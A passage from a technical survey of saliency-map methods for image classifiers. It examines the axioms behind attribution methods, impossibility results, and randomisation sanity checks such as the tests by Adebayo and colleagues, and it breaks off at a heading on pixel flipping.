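Integrated Gradients satisfies all six properties. The plain gradient violates completeness and sensitivity because it is zero wherever the score has levelled off. Guided Backpropagation violates sensitivity for the same reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation can violate implementation invariance because its rules depend on how the layers are arranged.

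Meeting most of these axioms is easy. Take a map that gives each of the $d$ pixels the same value:

$$a_i = \frac{S_c(x) - S_c(x')}{d}$$

On screen this map is a blank rectangle, yet it satisfies every axiom on the list except dummy. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) use a similar map to make the same point about their own two requirements, that the values add up to the score and that none is negative. Putting the whole score on the first pixel of every image would also meet both requirements.

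Adding the dummy axiom to completeness and linearity leaves only one possible map for a linear classifier, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that for a smooth classifier, any map satisfying these axioms equals the gradient times $(x - x')$ plus a remainder no larger than $LdM/2$, where $M$ is the greatest curvature of the score and $L$ limits how strongly the map reacts to a change in the classifier. They infer that the known faults of gradient times input may carry over to every method that satisfies them.

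The bound is loose for photographs. With 154,587 inputs, $d/2$ is about 77,000, so the bound guarantees a small remainder only if the classifier is very close to linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by rounding off the kinks, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the rounding gets finer.

For nonlinear classifiers, methods that satisfy all six axioms can still produce different maps. Suppose a score is the smaller of two pixel values, the photograph has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each pixel 1/2. Both methods satisfy all six axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

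The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that papers that justify a method with axioms each start from different axioms, and usually conclude that only their own method satisfies them all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sees an advantage in this approach, because stating the axioms turns a dispute that no experiment can settle into a modelling decision. That is a fair point, but a user usually wants to know something about the classifier, such as whether it relies on a watermark, and none of the axioms guarantees an answer. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that the axioms may not be sufficient for a useful explanation.

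### What complete and linear maps cannot tell the user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from a map about how the score responds to small changes to the photograph. It covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values). Here, a method is linear if, when the score is a sum of functions that each depend on one pixel, it gives each pixel the value it would get if that pixel's function were the whole score.

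A case with one relevant pixel shows the problem. The pixel has a brightness of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the baseline is 0. Any complete and linear method must give it the value $S(8) - S(0)$. The scores of the four classifiers below follow straight lines between the listed points and continue in the same direction beyond 8.

| Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Score at 8 | Value on the map | Effect of brightening by 1 |
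|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | +1 |
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | +1 |

Brightening a pixel with a map value of 8 could raise or lower the score, and a pixel with a value of 0 may or may not affect the score.

The main theorem generalises this. Choose any two ways in which the score might respond to a pixel near the photograph, and any rule that tries to tell them apart from the map alone. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest probability of recognising the first behaviour, over all classifiers that have it, and its specificity the same for the second. Then

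$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that pixel values can vary continuously around the photograph's value and that the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible classifiers is rich enough to include functions that behave in the chosen way near the photograph and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear classifiers don't, and the methods give correct answers for them.

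This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that training does not rule out classifiers with uninformative maps. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the map's sign disagrees with the slope in 25 to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of three image collections and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that pixel.

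On these images, however, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better, so the experiment doesn't show that completeness caused the poor results. The test is also harsh for a heatmap, because people look at regions and a single pixel seldom matters much. The theory distinguishes the methods more clearly, since for small enough changes the gradient always shows whether the score is sensitive to a pixel, while complete and linear methods don't guarantee this.

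The map values in the table are still correct measures of the effect of removal, because setting the pixel to the baseline would lower the score by 8 or by 0. Reading them as local sensitivity is a mistake.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then putting it to the classifier directly, by running it on many altered inputs. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of brightness, and the user wants to detect any response of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of width $\delta$. A bump of that height inside the range is at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so $n$ random trials find it with probability

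$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that can vary independently, such as those of a small watermark, the number of trials rises to roughly 20,000. If it keeps growing at that rate, twenty pixels would take about 200 million. Covering the whole watermark at once takes a single trial but tests only that one change.

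### A suppressor in a linear classifier

The axioms also determine what happens to a suppressor. In the earlier example, $x_1 = z + \eta$ combines the signal from the boat with unrelated sun glare, $x_2 = \eta$ is the glare alone, and the best linear classifier cancels the glare with weights of 1 and −1. With a black baseline, the only map that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity is $(x_1, -x_2)$:

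| Boat signal | Glare | Score | Value of patch 1 | Value of patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Glare makes both patches stand out even when there is no boat and the score is zero. A different baseline would change the numbers, but the second patch would still get a nonzero value whenever its brightness differed from the baseline's.

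The map shows importance in two of the earlier senses, local sensitivity and the effect of removal, but not in the sense of association with the label. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) points out that axioms like completeness match the behaviour of coefficients in linear models with independent features. The two patches aren't independent because they share the glare, so a large coefficient doesn't imply an association with the label.

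A method called PatternNet brings in the statistics of the data. It replaces a unit's weights $w$ with a pattern that depends on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs, in the form given by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top} \Sigma w}$$

In this example, $\Sigma w = (\mathrm{Var}(z), 0)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$. The second patch's entry is zero, even though darkening that patch alone would still raise the score. Image benchmarks with planted suppressors, covered later, judge methods by whether the features they highlight are associated with the label.

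### Why edges appear without learning

Many saliency maps trace the outlines of objects, which makes them look as if the network had recognised those objects. Adebayo and colleagues show how outlines can arise in a network that has learned nothing. Their example has one 3×3 filter $w$, a ReLU at every position, and a score that adds up all the outputs:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w*x)_{ij} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} w_{kl}\, x_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

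Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 otherwise. Away from the border, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

The gradient in this formula depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. The pixel's brightness does not appear in the formula. In an area of uniform brightness, all nine units receive the same input, so they are either all active or all inactive. Every pixel there gets the same value, which is the sum of the weights if the units are active and zero if they are not.

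At an edge, some units can be active while their neighbours are not. For example, a picture might have a vertical edge where brightness jumps from 1 to 5, and a filter might multiply the column to a unit's left by 3, the unit's own column by −1 and the column to its right by −1. Each multiplier is the sum of three weights.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
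| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Input to the ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The dark area and the bright area have the same gradient, and only the four columns around the edge differ.

This happens for most filters but not all. If all nine weights are positive, every unit is active and the map is uniform. Nine random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, all have the same sign in only one case out of 256. The edge must also be sharp enough to switch a unit on or off. With the filter above, a step from 1 to 1.2 leaves every unit active and doesn't show up in the map.

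Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks, where later layers give units different weights and uniform areas need not get a uniform value. Even in the one-layer network, the map correctly shows the derivative of the score, but viewers can't conclude from the outline of a bird in the map that the network has learned something about birds.

### Backward passes that forget the class

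Guided Backpropagation produces the maps with the cleanest outlines. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced this to the step that deletes negative signals. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, whose weights were all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

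Consider a small patch $y$ of the photograph. A filter $w$ is active on it if $w \cdot y > 0$, so the active filters all lean towards the patch, and their average points along it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. The ordinary gradient multiplies each active filter by its weight for the class. Those weights are positive and negative equally often, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, so the sum is a copy of the patch. Putting the patches back together approximately reproduces the photograph, whichever class the user asks about. (By this formula, each patch returns with the same strength, so faint patterns are amplified.)

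The result requires a large but realistic number of filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough when each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and their random network produced a recognisable cat with 256 larger filters. Small patches matter because reconstructing them takes few filters. A fully connected network, whose units each take the whole image as input, did worse with 70,000 hidden units than the convolutional network did with 64 filters.

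The proof does not cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random. For VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, Nie and colleagues argue that the learned filters discard some patches, such as those without edges, and that the rest is reconstructed the same way for every class. Part of their evidence is that two units in the first fully connected layer have similar histograms of incoming weights. This evidence is weak because a histogram doesn't show which input each weight belongs to.

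The experiments on the trained network are more convincing. Over 10,000 photographs, switching to another class changed the Guided Backpropagation map far less than it changed the gradient map. When adversarial noise made the network classify a panda as a "busby", the gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues found a different fault in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The version called α1β0 passes relevance down only through positive contributions. Deep Taylor Decomposition, from Montavon and colleagues, and a method called Excitation Backprop use the same rule. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

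$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots \to c\,\gamma^{\top}$$

Multiplying any vector $v$ by this limit gives $c\,(\gamma^{\top} v)$, which is always a multiple of $c$. The choice of class affects the map only through $v$, so it can change only the map's overall size, which normalisation removes.

A made-up network with two units per layer shows how quickly relevance maps with different starting points can converge. Suppose each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other unit in that lower layer. Relevance that starts entirely on the left unit is split 0.667 to 0.333 after one layer and 0.502 to 0.498 after five. If it starts on the right unit, the split after five layers is 0.498 to 0.502, so the two maps are practically identical.

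The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In convolutional layers, relevance spreads only to nearby positions, so convergence is slower and can be only local. The coarse location of the highlighted area may then still depend on the class even though the fine detail doesn't. Some practitioners use a different rule for the fully connected layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this made the coarse location depend on the class in VGG-16 but did not prevent global convergence in ResNet-50.

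To measure convergence, they started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and compared the results on 200 photographs. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and the basic rule that doesn't treat positive and negative contributions separately, which is ε-LRP with $\varepsilon = 0$. PatternNet also converged, so although it removes the suppressor for a linear classifier, its maps lose information about the class when the classifier is deep. Methods that use the true gradient or only the classifier's outputs don't have this problem.

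### Why a map can change when the score does not

A map may also depend on details that make no difference to the classification. One case, which Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues made known, is a constant shift of the input. Suppose a network's first layer computes $Wx + b$. A second network receives every image with a constant $m$ added and has the bias $b - Wm$ instead:

$$W(x + m) + (b - Wm) = Wx + b$$

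From there on the two networks are identical, so they give every photograph the same scores and gradients, but gradient times input differs. Suppose the first network stores white as 1 and black as 0, while the second stores white as 0 and black as −1. In the first network, a pixel where the derivative is 2 gets 2 if it is white and 0 if it is black. In the second, it gets 0 if it is white and −2 if it is black, so the highlight moves from the white pixels to the black ones.

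Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline changes in a similar way, because zero represents black for one network and white for the other. Using a baseline that represents the same picture for both networks removes the problem. Implementation invariance doesn't rule out the change, because the two networks are different functions of their numerical inputs.

Maps can also differ sharply between two photographs that look the same. For example, the score $S(x) = 3x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ for a single pixel stays within 0.01 of the line $3x$, but its slope, $3 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −7 and 13. The slope is 13 at $x = 0$ and about −4 at $x = 1/255$, which is one brightness level higher in an ordinary digital photograph.

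The cause is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit for a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$ and two nearby inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$:

$$\lVert \nabla f(\tilde{x}) - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\; \lVert w \rVert^2\, \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert$$

The gradient map can't change quickly if the curvature $H''$ and the weights are small. A similar bound holds for Integrated Gradients, but it also depends on the slope of $H$ and the distance from the baseline. Neither bound applies directly to a ReLU, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

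One remedy, associated with Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues, replaces each ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which rounds off the ReLU's corner. Its curvature is at most $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a steadier map, but the map explains a slightly different network from the one in use. SmoothGrad has a comparable effect. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, it almost eliminates the ripple in the example and returns a slope of 3, which is a better guide to large changes in brightness but a worse guide to tiny ones.

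Bhusal and colleagues instead change the training. They use adversarial training, which makes the network's outputs more stable by training it on images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors. They also add a block that blurs the feature maps after an early layer. They compare gradient maps on 1,000 test images from each collection, measuring sparsity (higher means that fewer pixels hold most of the map's total) and the change in the map relative to the change in the logits (lower is better).

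| Images | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Change relative to logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Clothing | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Clothing | Adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
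| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Blurring improves on adversarial training alone, but ordinary training has the lowest relative change on all three collections. That measure may be unfair to adversarial training, because steadier logits would raise the ratio even if the map changed no more than before. Under random noise in the image, the maps of the adversarially trained networks were more stable than those of the ordinary ones, and blurring helped further. However, the retrained networks are 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate, and their steadier maps describe them rather than the network the user started with.

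Bhusal and colleagues also note that people can deliberately alter a map without changing the predicted class.

Retraining raises a further problem when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different members of a correlated pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) at once. A faithful ranking has to change when networks rely on different features, so a map that stays the same after retraining isn't necessarily more accurate than one that changes.

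## Tests that randomise the model or its training labels

When retraining shifts a network's reliance from one feature to another, a faithful explanation map must change too. Randomisation tests extend this reasoning by destroying what the network has learned and comparing its maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it can't have been explaining what the network had learned.

Adebayo and colleagues designed two such tests and called them sanity checks, because a method should pass them before anyone relies on it. Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its maps unchanged. An invariance rules a method out only if it conflicts with the task. Someone looking for faults in a trained network, for example, can't use maps that would look the same if the network had never been trained.

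### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output and randomised one block of layers after another, recomputing the maps at each of 17 stages until no learned weights remained, a procedure called cascading randomisation. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers the maps depend on. They also ran these tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

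In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures, so that a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained networks until they reproduced over 95% of the training labels. A network can do this only by memorising individual pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The test compares the maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the true labels. If maps of CT scans stayed the same when the diagnoses were assigned at random, they could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

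Four measures showed how similar two maps were:

- the Spearman correlation of the signed values, which compares the order of the pixels from most positive to most negative
- the Spearman correlation of the absolute values, which compares only how strongly the pixels count
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares averages, variances and covariances in small windows
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the direction of edges in each part of a map

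Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with pure noise, the average score on each was within 0.002 of zero.

The two Spearman correlations can differ greatly. If randomising the weights reverses the sign of a random half of the pixel values but leaves their magnitudes unchanged, the absolute correlation is 1 and the signed correlation is about 0.

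### Which maps changed

Randomising the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed in any of the networks, however many layers were randomised. In Nie and colleagues' analysis, Guided Backpropagation returns a copy of the photograph when the filters are random, so its maps should barely change. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so its outlines presumably survive for the same reason.

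Guided Backpropagation failed almost completely in one test by Adebayo and colleagues, on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They made a map for one X-ray, replaced every weight in the network with a random number, and made the map again. The two maps were practically indistinguishable, even though the second network retained nothing from its training.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM values stayed about as high as those of Guided Backpropagation. Enlarged Grad-CAM maps are smooth, which may keep their SSIM high even when the highlighted area moves, but whether Grad-CAM passes still depends on the measure used.

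For a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of the bird after several blocks had been randomised. SSIM, HOG and the absolute correlation also remained high. But the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so whether the maps marked a pixel as counting for or against the class had become random.

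The shuffled labels produced a similar pattern. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlighted areas broke up. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed sign, but the digit remained easy to recognise. This test used only images of digits and clothing, and the black background of the digits makes the shape of the input unusually prominent.

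### How much of the similarity comes from the input

The split result for Integrated Gradients started a dispute. Before the full study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that trained and random networks produce similar maps, both to the eye and by measurement. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, tracing the result for Integrated Gradients on digits to two choices in the analysis.

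The first was the use of absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0. The second was counting the black pixels. With a black baseline, these pixels always get 0, and nearly 80% of a typical digit picture is black. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are positive and unrelated. The expected rank correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

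This is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are, so two unrelated maps look almost identical by this measure.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the absolute correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised. They got a similar correlation, 0.42, by multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors. The remaining similarity therefore came from the image, which Integrated Gradients multiplies into its map.

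In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on an Inception network by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third stage of the cascade. They recommend comparing the two versions of a map to see how much of its structure comes from the input. The version without the multiplication is a useful control, but its values no longer add up to the change in score.

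Sundararajan and Taly said that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy. They rebut the criticism of the values that Integrated Gradients computes, but it still applies to the pictures, because many displays use absolute values, and in those a viewer would see much the same digit in both maps.

### Why looking is a weak test

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanation methods with an edge detector, which uses neither a classifier nor training data. Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge detector most among the methods compared.

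The method's formula or the network's convolutions can carry a photograph's structure into a saliency map, so the map may show a recognisable object even if the network has learned nothing.

A viewer who already thinks the classifier recognises boats by their hulls will take the outline of a hull in the map as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. An edge detector, which ignores the classifier, would draw the same hull even if the classifier used only the water or had random weights. A sharp, sensible-looking map therefore gives the viewer little reason to prefer one account of the classifier over another.

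Visually comparing a scrambled network's map with the original is more useful than inspecting one map alone, because the viewer judges whether the two differ rather than whether one makes sense. This comparison would have exposed the X-ray maps at once. But it can also mislead, since the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after scrambling, even though their signed values were no longer correlated with the original ones.

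### When both networks deserve the same map

A map can also stay the same after randomisation because the correct explanation stays the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may well do so too. Any similarity between their maps would then be due more to the pictures than to the explanation method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

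They therefore built tasks in which training should change what matters:

- In the first, half of the digits had lost their bottom half, and the network had to tell complete digits from incomplete ones.
- The second added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit.
- The third put two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first object's group, so the network had to learn to disregard the baboon. It reached a test accuracy of about 77%.

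Guided Backpropagation passed in all three cases. In the image of an espresso and a baboon, its map for the trained network concentrated on the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these checks give no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

Their experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned, but they do not fully support their conclusion. The only evidence is example maps that the researchers compared by eye, which is the kind of judgement that the paper introducing the original tests warned against. A network trained on the pairs may also have stopped passing on information about baboons, in which case a method that copies whatever the filters let through would leave them out. Leaving out what the network no longer passes on is a weaker ability than telling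 apart two classes the network knows, which Guided Backpropagation failed to do with Selvaraju and colleagues' cat and dog.

### What survives when only the top layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the cascade to rank methods. Its ranking contradicts the one from tests that blur the highlighted pixels, where Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than gradients. They looked for the cause of this disagreement in the randomisation and in the similarity measures.

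Randomising a network's top layers leaves its learned lower layers intact. Binder and colleagues randomised every layer of VGG-16 above layer 12 and computed relevance maps. Faces, a hat and the outline of a fish still stood out, while a lake and a lawn stayed blank. They argue that this is correct, because if the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no layer above them can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank in both cases.

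Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose some channels entering a random layer are at least $K$ times as active as the others, and the new weights are normally distributed around zero. If the strong channels together contribute a positive amount to a unit, the weak ones exceed that amount with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}$$

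where $n$ is the number of channels in each group. With equal groups and $K = 10$, the probability is about 3%. It rises to 25% if the weak channels are a hundred times as numerous, so the effect depends on how concentrated the activity is.

Skip connections in a ResNet preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their earlier values, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either.

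Their other objection concerns SSIM, whose value for a small window depends on the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in the window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor small. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore do very well on the test while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so part of their good results may come from this noise.

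These are strong arguments against ranking methods by how fast their maps change. They are a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation's failure on the X-ray, because no learned layers remained in that network. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to compare two methods that both pass.

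### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, the smooth version, averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that speckle isn't mistaken for sensitivity to randomisation. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps then looked considerably more similar before and after randomisation, while Guided Backpropagation's result hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Speckle therefore explains some of the original differences between methods, but most of the gap remained.

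The efficient version drops similarity altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranks above gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. But a histogram contains no positions. If randomisation moved a highlight from the hull to the water without altering its values, the result would be zero, as though nothing had happened.

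Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed the same under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is fully reliable, the original test averaged between 0.52 and 0.69 across the settings, and the revised versions between 0.53 and 0.74. In some settings, maps of random numbers still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP. The maps from all the real methods changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so every method passes a test that requires only some change.

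### Results on newer networks

The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to three object detectors. On EfficientDet-D0, Guided Backpropagation did as well as Integrated Gradients, but that network has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, Guided Backpropagation did much worse. Part of the high SSIM on that network came from a checkerboard pattern that appeared in the maps when the weights were random.

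*FedXCrop* (2026) used the cascade on a classifier of crop diseases, with 40 pictures of apple leaves. The rank correlations with the original maps were:

| Layers randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also block 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
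| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of the SmoothGrad map. The correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.32 when blocks 14 to 17 became random, so the map depended on learned weights, but not much on those at the very top. Binder and colleagues would expect this pattern from a method that reflects the layers not yet randomised. The correlation of 0.26 in the fully random network is a better estimate of what the image and the architecture contribute by themselves.

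Some relevance methods still fail these tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, and tested it by randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. The maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper attributes this to the gradient shrinking as it passes through the network, which makes the maps more stable when the method splits the network at a deeper layer.

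Vision transformers have given mixed results. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of a small transformer from the top down and reports, based on example pictures, that this destroyed its own attention-based maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured how much the maps changed on a larger transformer, ViT-B/16. After full randomisation, maps from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones still had a rank correlation of 0.45 (ignoring sign) with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested.

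That paper also compared the backward calculations, treating each as a set of routes through the network with a probability for each route. The routes changed sharply at the first randomised layer and soon differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks, but the maps still looked partly alike. A method's calculation can therefore depend heavily on the weights even when the map shown to the user does not.

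Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME. Its maps come entirely from the classifier's scores, so scrambling the weights should change them wherever it changes the scores of the masked copies. But the maps often change with the random seed alone, as *SAM* (2020) also found, so a fair test would need to compare two runs on the unchanged network as a control. If those two runs overlap by only 0.4 on the Jaccard index, as Tan and colleagues found, an overlap of 0.4 between maps from the original and scrambled networks would not count as a pass. The test could also detect the opposite fault, maps that are stable only because nearly every copy is the untouched photograph.

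The same check could apply to counterfactual images. If a generator produced the same smile when guided by a randomised classifier, the smile would come from the generator.

### What a failure and a pass allow one to conclude

A failure counts most when the whole network is random. If the map is still nearly the same, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned, at least for that network and that kind of picture, so it is unsuitable for finding shortcuts. A failure in the first stages of a cascade means less, because the lower layers still contain learned features. Testers also need to rule out the possibility that the same map is correct for both networks, which they can do with pictures in which two objects compete. Adebayo and colleagues allow methods that fail to be used for tasks where knowing the network's architecture is enough, but few people who want to explain a classification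 have such a task.

We can conclude much less from a pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient. A method that passes would still pass if we reversed the sign of every value in its maps, or showed the user the map for "person" under the heading "boat". The altered maps would be wrong, but they depend on the weights exactly as much as the originals. For the classifier that recognises boats by the water, a map of the hull could pass as easily as a map of the water. Choosing between them requires a test that changes the image and leaves the network unchanged.

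## Tests that remove the highlighted pixels

Covering the water in the boat photograph should show which of the two maps is right. If the classifier relies on water, its score for "boat" should drop sharply when the water is covered and barely change when the hull is. Removal tests apply this idea to a whole map by removing pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording the score after each step.

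### Pixel flipping

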